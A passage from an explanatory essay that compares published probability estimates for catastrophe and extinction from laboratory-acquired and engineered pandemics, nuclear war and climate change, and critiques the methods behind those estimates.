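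Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, dispute most of these changes. With no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as three divided by 2,044, or 0.15%, which is only slightly below their original 0.2%. They call the factor of ten for better safety arbitrary. They also say that vaccines and drugs already helped lower the recorded infection rate, so Fouchier counts some of that protection twice. They think treatment would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times, and they know of no data on the effect of quarantine.

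A specially designed laboratory should be safer than average, as Fouchier argues. But he multiplies his reductions in risk as if they would fail independently, and several depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one infection in twenty went unnoticed, the infected workers would receive neither drugs nor quarantine. If those infections spread at the original rates, they alone would raise his estimate of onward spread about a thousandfold. Lipsitch and Inglesby also mention three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff moved dangerous material out of containment because they believed it was harmless. The risk Fouchier calculates, once in 33 billion years, is far smaller than the chance that his argument contains an error.

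The difference matters more when many laboratories do the same work. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) reports that 14 laboratories were working on modified avian influenza in 2017. If that number stayed constant for a century, Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates would imply a 13% to 75% chance of at least one accidental pandemic, while Fouchier's would imply a chance of at most about one in 24 million.

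None of these is a probability of extinction. The corrected death toll in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) is between 20 million and 1.6 billion, and most of humanity would survive even at the upper figure.

### Natural and engineered pandemics compared

The published estimates for extinction or existential catastrophe are much further apart for engineered pandemics than for natural ones.

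| Estimate | Natural pandemics | Engineered pandemics | Outcome and horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 Oxford survey | 0.05% | 2% | Extinction by 2100 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, research | – | 0.00016–0.008% | Existential catastrophe, one century |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, terrorism | – | 0.014% | Extinction, one century |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, war | – | 0.005% | Extinction, one century |
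| Ord, 2020 | 0.01% | 3.3% | Existential catastrophe, one century |
| Fodor, 2020 | – | 0.0002% | Extinction this century |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | – | 0.01% | Extinction by 2100 |
| XPT experts, 2022 | – | 1% | Extinction by 2100 |

Ord repeated his figures in 2024, so they are the most recent in the table.

The survey's estimate of 0.05% for natural pandemics is about five times the tightest survival limit for all natural hazards combined. The participants may have thought that modern travel had made natural diseases more dangerous, and the limit doesn't rule this out. According to Beard and colleagues, David Manheim's review of estimates of natural pandemic risk found considerable uncertainty about how far past patterns apply today.

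For engineered pandemics, the highest estimate is about 20,000 times the lowest. The calculations from records are all below 0.02%, while the three highest figures come from judgement. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their calculations conservative because past attacks can't reflect future technology that might make advanced biological weapons much easier to build. Someone who expects such technology has good reason to give an estimate above 0.02%, but can't work out from the records how much higher it should be.

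## Nuclear war: how likely it is, and how likely to end humanity

An estimate of the extinction risk from nuclear war depends on the chance that a war happens and the chance that it kills everyone or leaves survivors who never rebuild. Eighty years of crises and false alarms provide some evidence about how likely a war is, but past experience provides almost no evidence about whether it would end humanity. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, in which two bombs were dropped and only one side had them.

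The term "nuclear war" also covers very different events. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, gives the example of a war with only a few high-altitude explosions that produce electromagnetic pulses, which might not be a global catastrophe. A war in which the United States and Russia fired most of their arsenals certainly would be. An estimate for the first kind of war can't be used as an estimate for the second.

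### Hellman's four steps from a crisis to a full-scale war

In 2008 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, published what appears to have been the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He considered only one trigger, a crisis over Cuba, and divided the path to full-scale war into four steps. He explains the steps in plain English for his students in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012).

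| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | Three such events between 1960 and 2010 |
| It leads to a major crisis | 1 in 3 | One of the three did, in 1962 |
| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis | 10–50% | Opinions of people who took part in 1962, adjusted by Hellman |
| A full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | Judgement |

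Multiplying these conditional estimates gives the yearly risk:

$$0.06 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times (0.1 \text{ to } 0.5) \times (0.1 \text{ to } 0.5) = 0.0002 \text{ to } 0.005$$

The result is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. At a constant rate, that comes to between 2% and 39% a century. Hellman compares it with the safety standard for a modern nuclear power plant and concludes that living under deterrence is as dangerous as living with 200 to 5,000 such plants built around one's home. The long-run risk matters because some officials expect to rely on deterrence indefinitely. In a later chapter, Hellman quotes James Schlesinger, a former US defence secretary, who thought the country would need it "more or less in perpetuity".

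Multiplying the first two steps gives only the rate of crises, because the number of events cancels out. Hellman counted three events in 50 years, one of which became a crisis, so the result is one crisis in 50 years, or 2% a year. The other two events were Ronald Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Adding a fourth event that did not become a crisis would raise the first number and lower the second, leaving the product unchanged.

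The argument depends mostly on the third step. President Kennedy put the chance of war in 1962 at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at about 1%. Hellman discounts Bundy's estimate because the Americans didn't know how dangerous the situation was. Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. That is a good reason to think Bundy was too optimistic, but it doesn't show that 10% is the lowest reasonable figure. If the lower end for this step were Bundy's 1% instead, Hellman's range for the annual risk would start at 0.002%.

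Kennedy may also have meant a full-scale war and not just the use of one weapon. If so, his estimate already includes the fourth step, and multiplying by another 10–50% makes the result too low. Hellman knows this but includes the step anyway to avoid seeming alarmist. Beard and colleagues criticise him for openly cherry-picking evidence for this purpose. They also warn that multiplying all the low ends of several ranges together, and all the high ends together, exaggerates the uncertainty, because the inputs are less likely to all be at their lowest, or all at their highest, than any one of them is.

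Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that doesn't involve Cuba. But if his figures for Cuba are too high, the total risk from all crises could still fall below his range.

He has since argued that the danger has grown. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman 2022) compares the risk before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during it to playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, that is a rise from about 1% a year to 17%. The war went on for more than three years after the invasion without any use of nuclear weapons, but this is only weak evidence against his estimate, because even at 17% a year the chance of avoiding nuclear war for three years is 58%.

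### A fault tree for war by mistake

Hellman's chain has a single route to war. For failures with several possible causes, engineers often draw a fault tree. They put the failure at the top and work backwards through the events that could produce it. If a failure needs several conditions at once, they join them with "and" and multiply the probabilities. If any one of several events is enough, they join them with "or" and add their rates when the events are rare.

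*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents such a tree for a war between the United States and Russia that begins when one country mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The tree excludes deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches.

Barrett and colleagues base it on American procedure, which has three stages. When one kind of sensor detects a possible missile, officers hold a Missile Display Conference. If a second kind of sensor confirms the signal, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they still have high confidence that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference, and the president has to decide whether to launch before the missiles arrive. In a crisis, a signal from only one kind of sensor may be enough to reach the last stage if nobody can explain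 the signal in time. Barrett and colleagues assume that the Russian system works in roughly the same way.

The yearly rate of war is then a sum over the different kinds of false alarm:

$$\text{rate} = \sum_i x_i \times p_{i1} \times p_{i2} \times \cdots$$

Here $x_i$ is how often alarm $i$ occurs in a year, and each $p$ is the chance that one of the safeguards against it fails.

American data on the frequency of alarms cover 1977 to 1983. Each year, officers held between 43 and 255 first-stage conferences and either none or two second-stage conferences. Barrett and colleagues take the annual chance of a crisis from Hellman, with a most likely value of 2% and a range from zero to 6%. They assume that a crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days.

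The chance that a leader would launch is much harder to estimate, because no leader ever has. Barrett and colleagues know of only one alarm that reached the final stage, in 1995, when Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a missile from an American submarine. For a failure that has never happened in $n$ opportunities, they start by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then update on the record. The resulting distribution has an average of $1/(n+2)$, so one alarm without a launch gives an average launch probability of one in three. A different starting belief could give a much lower number, and one case is too little evidence to tell which starting belief is right.

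They ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each input from its range instead of choosing a single best value. This gave a distribution of yearly probabilities.

| When a leader might act on a false alarm | Mean | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In calm periods or in a crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02–7% |
| Only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001–5% |

The first interval spans a factor of 350, and the second a factor of 5,000. The means are well above the medians because a minority of runs gave very high probabilities. For anyone who accepts the distribution, the mean is the right figure for the probability of war next year, but it depends heavily on those runs.

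The historical record rules out only high yearly risks of accidental nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one is enough to reject, with 95% confidence, a yearly risk above 8%. If the yearly risk were 7%, the chance of going that long without an accidental nuclear war would still be about 7%, and at a yearly risk of 2% it would be nearly one half.

Barrett and colleagues list several other weaknesses in their own work. Their alarm data were 30 years old when they published, and they had no comparable Russian data. They also think their estimate for the chance of a crisis is probably too high, because it comes mostly from the Cold War. On the other hand, they left out many ways the system could fail. Beard and colleagues add that fault trees generally deal poorly with causes that affect several parts of a system at once. For example, a crisis could produce more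 ambiguous signals just when leaders most expect an attack, whereas Barrett and colleagues assume that false alarms arrive at random.

A fault tree can be useful for comparing precautions even if its total is unreliable. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm. In the calculation, this reduces the median risk from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. An error in the estimated frequency of crises would change both figures, but the submarines would probably still be worth moving.

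### Lundgren's near misses

No nuclear war has started by accident, but there have been many accidents and false alarms. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) uses them to estimate how dangerous the Cold War was. He considers three routes to war: a crisis that leads to deliberate attack, a mishap mistaken for an attack, and a conventional war that escalates.

He starts with a published list of 20 American mishaps and assumes the Soviets had about as many. He counts an ordinary mishap as one unit of risk if it happened during a crisis and half a unit if it happened in calm times. A false warning of incoming missiles counts as five units, because leaders would have 15 minutes or less to find the error. With some later additions, the total is 100 units.

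His starting belief is that each unit has a 10% chance of being mistaken for enemy action, held with the strength of five earlier observations. He then counts one actual mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm without any hard evidence that it was. The first calculation below includes the incident, and the second leaves it out:

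$$\frac{0.5+1}{5+100} \approx 1.4\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.5+0}{5+95} = 0.5\%$$

Lundgren puts the risk of war from mishaps during the Cold War at 34.9% with the 1983 Petrov incident and 14.6% without it. More than half of the estimate therefore depends on how he classifies that incident. Petrov correctly reported the alarm as false. Lundgren counts the incident as a mistake because the Soviet system had failed and only Petrov's departure from procedure corrected it. Someone who thinks that officers like Petrov are part of the system could reasonably count it as a success.

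A long list of near misses is hard to interpret because each one is evidence both that dangerous situations are common and that people can get out of them. Lundgren counts Able Archer, a NATO exercise that alarmed Soviet leaders in November 1983, as three false missile warnings. Removing it from his calculation raises the risk per unit from 1.4% to 1.7%, because there are then fewer cases in which people avoided a mistake. The total risk falls only slightly, from 34.9% to 33.2%.

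For crises, Lundgren starts with an estimate of 21.3% for the Cuban crisis, the midpoint between Bundy's 1% and Kennedy's 41.7%, which is itself the middle of the range Kennedy gave. The choice of average matters a great deal when opinions are so far apart, and a geometric mean, which treats being ten times too high and ten times too low as equally bad, would have given 6.5%. Lundgren then lowers his estimate because neither side made a major attack in 1962 or in later crises, and arrives at 14.3% for all the crises of the Cold War together.

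Lundgren estimates that the crises and mishaps that actually occurred carried a combined 44.3% chance of nuclear war over 44 years, or 1.3% a year. He also considers what might have occurred. The superpowers went through no major crisis after 1976, when he thinks pressure to launch on warning had become severe. He estimates that a repeat of the Cuban crisis in those years would have had a 37% chance of causing nuclear war, compared with 14% in 1962. Including the possibility of such a crisis, and of a conventional war, raises his total to 60.9%, or 2.1% a year.

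Halving or doubling his ten main assumptions, all in the same direction, moves the 60.9% down to 16.4% or up to 94.7%. He insists that this doesn't entitle people to believe whatever they like within the range. He is right, but a range this wide means his title question has no firm answer, even for a period that is already over.

### Why Baum and colleagues gave no total

Each of these calculations covers only some routes to war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) is an attempt to cover them all. It defines nuclear war as one state attacking another with nuclear weapons, so a terrorist bomb counts only if it leads to such an attack. It identifies 14 scenarios in two branches, depending on whether a state intends to strike first or does so because it believes it is retaliating. It also compiles 60 historical incidents, perhaps the largest collection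 of its kind.

"A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War" lists 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but it does not estimate probabilities, on the grounds that this would need a lot of guesswork and would probably give badly mistaken results. Turning the incidents into a probability requires judging how close each came to war, and historians disagree about this. Some argue that many came very close, others that none has since 1945.

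Conflicting accounts of one of the Soviet submarines that Hellman mentions show how hard it is to estimate the risk from a near miss. In October 1962, American ships dropped depth charges to force the submarine to the surface. By some accounts, its commander ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, and only the refusal of another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, prevented a launch. By others, the commander never came close to firing, and Arkhipov merely helped to calm him. The incident might add several percentage points to the risk in 1962 if the first version is right, but almost nothing if the second is.

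The list of incidents is also incomplete. The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that governments keep many close calls secret, so the public cases give a lower bound at best. Governments may not have a better estimate either. RAND, an American research organisation, found that the United States doesn't appear to have a consistent method for assessing the risk of accidental nuclear war.

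Declining to give a total was probably the right decision, but other people have still needed one, and most of them have asked experts or forecasters.

### Polls and forecasts of nuclear war

In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar asked national security experts for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The average answer was 29%, but Barrett and colleagues report that the most common answer was 5%. They suspect that the survey's design pushed answers up, because people tend to spread their answers over whatever scale they see. They also report that 79% of respondents expected terrorists, not a government, to be responsible. If governments account for the remaining 21% of the risk, the average answer implies a yearly probability of about 0.7% for an attack by a state.

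Ten years later, the think tank PS21 polled 50 experts on the chance of a nuclear war that kills more people than the Second World War. Their average estimate was 6.8% over 25 years.

In Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia*, Luisa Rodriguez combined evidence from the historical record, expert opinion and forecasters, including those at Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters. She estimated a 1.1% chance per year of any nuclear war and a 0.38% chance per year of one between the United States and Russia. Averaging reduces the influence of a single bad source, but the sources have to concern roughly the same war, and the Lugar and PS21 estimates concern different ones.

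In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters from a group called Samotsvety estimated the risk of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon within the next month. They put the chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO that killed at least one person at 0.067%, and a Londoner's chance of death at about 24 in a million. Individual estimates of the risk of death ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a difference of nearly seven orders of magnitude. The nuclear policy expert J. Peter Scoblic replied with an estimate more than ten times as high as the group's. He was less hopeful that a nuclear exchange would stop short of cities like London.

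In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had organised the XPT, published a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

The table converts all these estimates to yearly rates. Samotsvety's figure is its one-month forecast multiplied by 12, although the group was forecasting an unusually tense month.

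| Estimate | Yearly probability | Which war |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | 0.02–0.5% | Full-scale US–Russian war after a crisis over Cuba |
| Barrett and colleagues, 2013 | 2% (mean) | US–Russian war after a false alarm |
| Lundgren, 2013 | 2.1% | Any nuclear war by three routes, during the Cold War |
| Lugar's survey, 2005 | 3.4% | Any nuclear attack, including by terrorists |
| PS21, 2015 | 0.28% | A war deadlier than the Second World War |
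| Rodriguez, 2019 | 1.1% | Any nuclear war |
| Rodriguez, 2019 | 0.38% | Any US–Russian nuclear war |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 0.8% | A Russia–NATO exchange with at least one death |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | 0.24% | More than ten million deaths |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 0.05% | More than ten million deaths |

Much of the variation comes from the definitions. The highest figure includes terrorism, and the figures for wars with many millions of deaths are all below 0.3%. But some central estimates can't both be right. A war that starts with a false alarm is only one kind of US–Russian nuclear war, yet Barrett and colleagues' mean for it is five times Rodriguez's figure for all kinds. Their interval does include her figure.

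Aird has compiled nuclear estimates in a separate database from his existential risk estimates, which makes sense because hardly any of the numbers above are estimates of existential risk.

### Do experts agree once they have the same scenario?

Experts may disagree because each imagines a different crisis. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes an experiment that removed much of this difference. In three workshops in 2024, 36 nuclear specialists, country experts and forecasters read short descriptions of imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the chance that it would cross a series of thresholds: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, use of nuclear weapons by the adversary in the region, use of nuclear weapons by the United States,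 and a nuclear attack on an American state.

The participants' estimates still diverged when they considered the same scenarios. In one of the crises with China, their estimates of the probability of an attack on an American state differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, one participant's numbers would imply such an attack after about 11 seconds, and another's after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

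The difference between two extremely small probabilities may not mean much, since both amount to "this won't happen". The participants also disagreed about how a war would come about. In one North Korean scenario, one person was almost certain that an attack on the United States would follow directly from the initial crisis. Another was certain that it would come only after every other threshold had been crossed. Specialists were no more or less pessimistic than forecasters.

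These are conditional estimates, so turning them into a yearly risk requires knowing how often such crises occur. The definition of nuclear use was also very broad and included a test explosion outside the country's own territory. Still, people who had spent a day discussing the same page of facts gave estimates that differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians in the previous table agree partly because taking a median removes that spread.

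The participants were more hopeful about what would follow the first use of a nuclear weapon. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear war was most likely to end before the United States used its own weapons, and least likely to reach an American state. If these estimates are right, most nuclear wars would be far too small to threaten humanity's survival.

### From war to extinction

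Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century. The median estimate in the 2008 Oxford survey was a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, and the futurist Alexey Turchin also gave about 1%. Pamlin and Armstrong gave 0.005%, 200 times lower than the survey median, for an outcome that includes permanent collapse.

Participants in three of the group exercises also estimated the risk of a very severe nuclear war, so we can see how much of the disagreement is about the chance of such a war and how much is about the chance that it would end humanity. The last column is the chance of extinction divided by the chance of the severe war.

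| Estimate | Severe nuclear war | Extinction | Implied chance of extinction after such a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 Oxford survey | 10% (at least a billion deaths by 2100) | 1% | 10% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | 5% (severe enough to risk permanent collapse, within a century) | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| XPT experts, 2022 | 8% (more than 10% of humanity dies by 2100) | 0.55% | 7% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 4% (more than 10% of humanity dies by 2100) | 0.074% | 2% |

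The estimates of how likely a severe nuclear war is differ by a factor of only 2.5, while the implied chances that such a war would lead to extinction differ by a factor of 100. Most of the gap between these extinction estimates therefore comes from different views of what would happen after the war. Arguments about Kennedy, Petrov and false alarms concern the likelihood of war, so they bear on only a small part of the gap.

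Blast, fire and fallout couldn't reach everybody, so the main route to extinction is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail around the world. Researchers disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos had earlier simulated a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and found that little of the soot would rise that high.

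This dispute greatly affects the expected number of deaths, but it has less effect on the probability of extinction. If the sceptics are right, there is hardly any known way for a nuclear war to kill everybody. Even if they are wrong, billions of people would probably survive, or at least hundreds of millions in the worst estimates. Lundgren assumes that a war followed by nuclear winter would kill 80% of humanity. Today that would leave about 1.6 billion survivors, more than 200,000 times the 7,000 that Fodor thought might be enough to rebuild the population. Extinction would then require a further disaster, such as a pandemic among starving people or a second war. Climate models also cannot estimate the chance that the survivors never rebuild.

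David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how to feed people after such a disaster, made this second step explicit. He multiplied the yearly probability of a full-scale war by the share of humanity's future potential that the war would destroy:

$$\text{yearly loss} = P(\text{war in a year}) \times \text{share of future potential lost}$$

His result is a loss of 0.29% of future potential a year. Sandberg's comparable estimate is 0.051%. At a constant rate, these come to about 25% and 5% over a century, or 250 and 50 times Ord's estimate.

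The comparison isn't quite fair, because Ord estimates the chance of losing nearly everything, while Denkenberger and Sandberg also include partial losses. If the survivors of a war built a civilisation that was permanently 10% worse than ours would have been, Ord's estimate would leave it out, but theirs would count it as a 10% loss. Most of their totals could come from cases like this.

But the numbers behind the calculation are also weak. Denkenberger's share of potential lost comes from a survey with seven responses. The result depends just as much on the probability of war. If that probability is 2% a year, the mean from Barrett and colleagues, a yearly loss of 0.29% would correspond to a war that destroys 14.5% of the future. Keeping the 14.5% but using Rodriguez's 0.38% for a US–Russian war would reduce the loss to about 0.055% a year, close to Sandberg's figure. A reader could therefore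 move from one estimate to the other by changing only the probability of war.

### Extrapolating from the deaths in past wars

Vasco Grilo, who disputed Ord's nuclear estimate in the comments on *The Precipice Revisited*, has also tried to estimate the risk without the two-step calculation. He took annual war deaths over the past six centuries, fitted many different probability distributions to the worst years, and extrapolated them to the death of everyone. This gave a probability of well under one in a trillion a year for a war that causes extinction. As with Fouchier's estimate for laboratory accidents, an error in the method is far more likely than the event, and Grilo accepts that his figure could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

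His approach is a useful corrective to simple power laws, which can exaggerate the risk of the very largest wars. The Second World War, the deadliest on record, killed about 3% of humanity. A claim that a future war could kill everyone needs an explanation of why that war would be so much deadlier.

However, nuclear weapons are an explanation, and they didn't exist for most of those six centuries. They may have made wars between great powers rarer but much worse. Lundgren's central estimate is that the nuclear threat prevents about 65% of the general wars that would otherwise occur, but he also thinks a nuclear war could easily be more than five times as destructive as a conventional one, or more than 50 times if nuclear winter follows. Data from before 1945 can't show this change, and great powers haven't fought a nuclear war with each other since then. The record also consists mainly of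 deaths in the fighting, whereas most deaths in a nuclear winter would come from famine, many of them in countries that took no part in the war.

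## Climate change: from temperature probabilities to extinction probabilities

An estimate of the extinction risk from climate change, like one for nuclear war, depends on how likely the world is to warm by a certain amount and how likely that much warming is to end humanity. Climate scientists have much evidence about warming but almost none about whether it could kill everybody. People often confuse the two probabilities because "a 10% chance of catastrophic climate change" could mean either.

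### Where the fat tail comes from

In *Climate Shock* (2015), the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman put the chance of more than 6°C of warming at 11% under the policies of the time. They combined a projection of emissions with the range that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave for climate sensitivity, which is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Each doubling adds about the same amount of warming. If $S$ is the sensitivity and $C$ the concentration of greenhouse gases in parts per million (ppm), compared with 280 before industrialisation, then:

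$$\text{warming} = S \times \log_2(C/280)$$

The projected concentration was about 700 ppm, or 1.32 doublings of the pre-industrial level, so warming exceeds 6°C if climate sensitivity (the warming per doubling) is above about 4.5°C. That was the top of the IPCC's "likely" range, 1.5–4.5°C. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, which leaves up to 34% outside the range, or up to 17% above it if the remainder is split equally between the two ends. Wagner and Weitzman's 11% probability of warming above 6°C is consistent with this.

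A distribution has a fat tail if extreme values remain much more likely than they would be on a bell curve. Climate sensitivity may have one because warming causes further warming, for example by melting ice that reflects sunlight. Without such feedbacks, a doubling would warm the world by about 1.2°C. If feedbacks return a fraction $f$ of any warming as additional warming, the total is:

$$S = \frac{1.2}{1-f}$$

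Raising $f$ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the sensitivity from 2.4°C to 3°C, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 increases it from 4°C to 6°C. Even if scientists are equally likely to have set $f$ too high or too low, the possible warming extends much further above the central estimate than below it. Wagner and Weitzman, in *Potentially large equilibrium climate sensitivity tail uncertainty*, cite Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker among the researchers who argued that this upper tail is long.

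A fat tail adds little to the chance of a climate sensitivity above 6°C. A bell curve with an average of 3°C and a standard deviation of 1.5°C gives a 2% chance, and a skewed curve fitted to Wagner and Weitzman's figures gives about 3%. The relative difference is much larger above 9°C, where the chances are 0.003% and 0.3%.

These figures are easy to misquote. HuffPost's *The fat tail of climate change risk* gives a chance of nearly 10% that a doubling of greenhouse gases leads to 6°C. Wagner and Weitzman's figure for a doubling is about 3%, and their 11% is for 700 ppm. The 11% is also not a forecast for 2100, because, as Roe and Bauman point out, the oceans warm very slowly and the highest climate sensitivities take the longest to have their full effect.

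### "Unknown" warming above 5°C

In *Well below 2 °C* (2017), the climate scientists Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan classified warming above 1.5°C as dangerous, above 3°C as catastrophic and above 5°C as "unknown". According to UC San Diego's *New Climate Risk Classification Created to Account for Potential “Existential” Threats*, the unknown consequences include potentially existential threats, and the world has not experienced warming above 5°C for at least 20 million years.

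Xu and Ramanathan consider a central estimate of warming, with about a 50% chance, and a "low-probability high-impact" estimate, with a 5% chance. IGSD's *Well below 2ºC* (2017), a summary of their paper, gives a 5% chance of catastrophic warming by 2050 without much faster cuts in emissions, and warns that the world could approach the "unknown" category by 2100. Xu and Ramanathan chose the 5% level and calculated the temperature that corresponds to it.

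In Scientific American's *The Window Is Closing to Avoid Dangerous Global Warming*, Ramanathan asks how many of us would put our grandchildren on a plane with a one in 20 chance of crashing. In this analogy, the crash is reaching the "unknown" category, warming above 5°C. If warming above 5°C had a 1% chance of ending humanity, the plane's chance of crashing would be one in 2,000, which is 100 times lower but still a terrible risk to take with one's grandchildren.

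### What changed after 2015

In 2021 the IPCC's sixth assessment narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity to 2.5–4°C. It also lowered the level that sensitivity has a 5% chance of exceeding, from 6°C to 5°C. But the bottom of the likely range rose, and *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* calls the news on sensitivity mixed.

A skewed curve fitted to the new best estimate of 3°C and the new upper limit of 5°C gives about a 1% chance of more than 6°C of warming after a doubling of CO2, down from 3%. At 700 ppm, the chance is still about 9%, close to the original 11%. Wagner had made a similar point about a narrower range in BloombergQuint's *Why Alarm Over Climate Change Is Not Alarmism*, writing that his book's assumptions were conservative enough to roughly match that range.

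*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the IPCC's sixth assessment for an 18% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. That would make the risk at 700 ppm higher than Wagner and Weitzman thought. But the 18% figure is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's own ranges, which leave at most a 17% chance of sensitivity above 4°C if the probability outside the range is split equally between the two ends.

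Lower emission projections have made a larger difference. In *Good news on climate change* (2021), John Halstead, who studies climate risk, and a co-author argued that the probability of the highest standard emissions scenario had fallen to well below 5%. That scenario assumes an enormous expansion of coal, but solar power has become cheap much faster than expected. Between 2010 and 2020 the investment cost of solar fell by 15% a year, while none of 2,905 model projections had it falling by more than 6% a year. Halstead and his co-author concluded that 2.5–3°C was the most likely warming under current policy and that the chance of more than 6°C was well below 1%.

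Some of the drop from 11% to below 1% arises because the two estimates measure different things. Wagner and Weitzman estimate the eventual warming if concentrations stay at 700 ppm forever. Halstead and his co-author assume that emissions stop in 2100, after which the oceans absorb carbon dioxide and concentrations fall. This is more realistic than assuming a fixed concentration, but they acknowledge that emissions could continue after 2100 or governments could abandon their climate policies.

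### Estimates of the risk to humanity

Ord's estimate for climate change, 0.1% over a century, is ten times Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.01%.

A third estimate shows the two steps separately. It comes from a profile of extreme climate change that the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours announced in *New report* (2016). Aird records that the profile's author, Roman Duda, gave a 0.5–10% chance of more than 5°C of warming within 100 years and thought that such warming would reduce humanity's future potential by about 20%. Aird multiplied these to get 0.1–2%, but warned that he might have misinterpreted Duda. The result is an expected loss, so it isn't strictly a probability of extinction. But readers can update it if the chance of warming changes. If the chance of more than 5°C is now at most 1%, for example, the top of the range falls from 2% to 0.2%.

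80,000 Hours later became less worried about climate change. According to a comment on *Climate change problem profile* (2022), it guessed that climate change contributes at most about one in 1,000 to other existential risks, roughly ten times the risk it poses directly.

In *Climate change & longtermism*, Halstead (2022) makes the most detailed case for a low number. His best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe is about one in 100,000, and he struggles to get it above one in 1,000. The 2025 *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* repeats these figures and stresses that 19 experts vetted his work. The experts could check his claims about crops or ice sheets, but the final number is a holistic judgement.

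| Estimate | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | 0.01% | Extinction or permanent collapse within a century |
| 80,000 Hours, 2016 | 0.1–2% | Expected loss of future potential from warming above 5°C |
| Ord, 2020 | 0.1% | Existential catastrophe within a century |
| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | About 0.1% at most | Contribution to other existential risks |
| Halstead, 2022 | 0.001% | Indirect existential catastrophe |

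The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumes a 0.1% chance per year of extinction from any cause, so its figure doesn't belong in this table.

### The case for low numbers

The main argument for low extinction probabilities is that nobody knows of a plausible way for emissions to make the whole planet uninhabitable. Some estimates put all recoverable fossil fuels at less than 1.6 trillion tonnes of carbon, on top of about 0.65 trillion already emitted. The IPCC's best estimate is 1.65°C of warming per trillion tonnes, with a likely range of 1.0–2.3°C. Burning all the recoverable fuel would therefore bring total warming to about 3.7°C, or 5.2°C at the top of the likely range, although methane and other gases would add to this.

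Halstead argues that even warming above 6°C would not destroy global agriculture, though it would impose large costs on the poorest countries. He also concludes that tipping points, thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system change abruptly or irreversibly, would not cause extinction. In *Climate change and longtermism*, he expects sea level to rise slowly, most likely by 75 centimetres this century and about 10 metres over 10,000 years.

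People already live in very different climates, with average annual temperatures of about 10°C in Britain and 25°C in South Asia, and our hominid ancestors survived when the world was about 4°C warmer. This is good evidence that warming of a few degrees wouldn't kill everybody, but weaker evidence that civilisation would survive, because those ancestors had no farms or cities.

The most worrying physical possibility may be a loss of low clouds over the oceans. In one simulation, the clouds broke up at about 1,300 ppm of CO₂, adding roughly 8°C of warming. The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes large uncertainties about this result and about methane from thawing permafrost. It treats the chance of extinction or collapse from climate change as unsettled and gives no new probability. Lower emissions make 1,300 ppm much less likely, but the clouds might break up at a lower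 concentration.

### Has anyone studied the worst cases?

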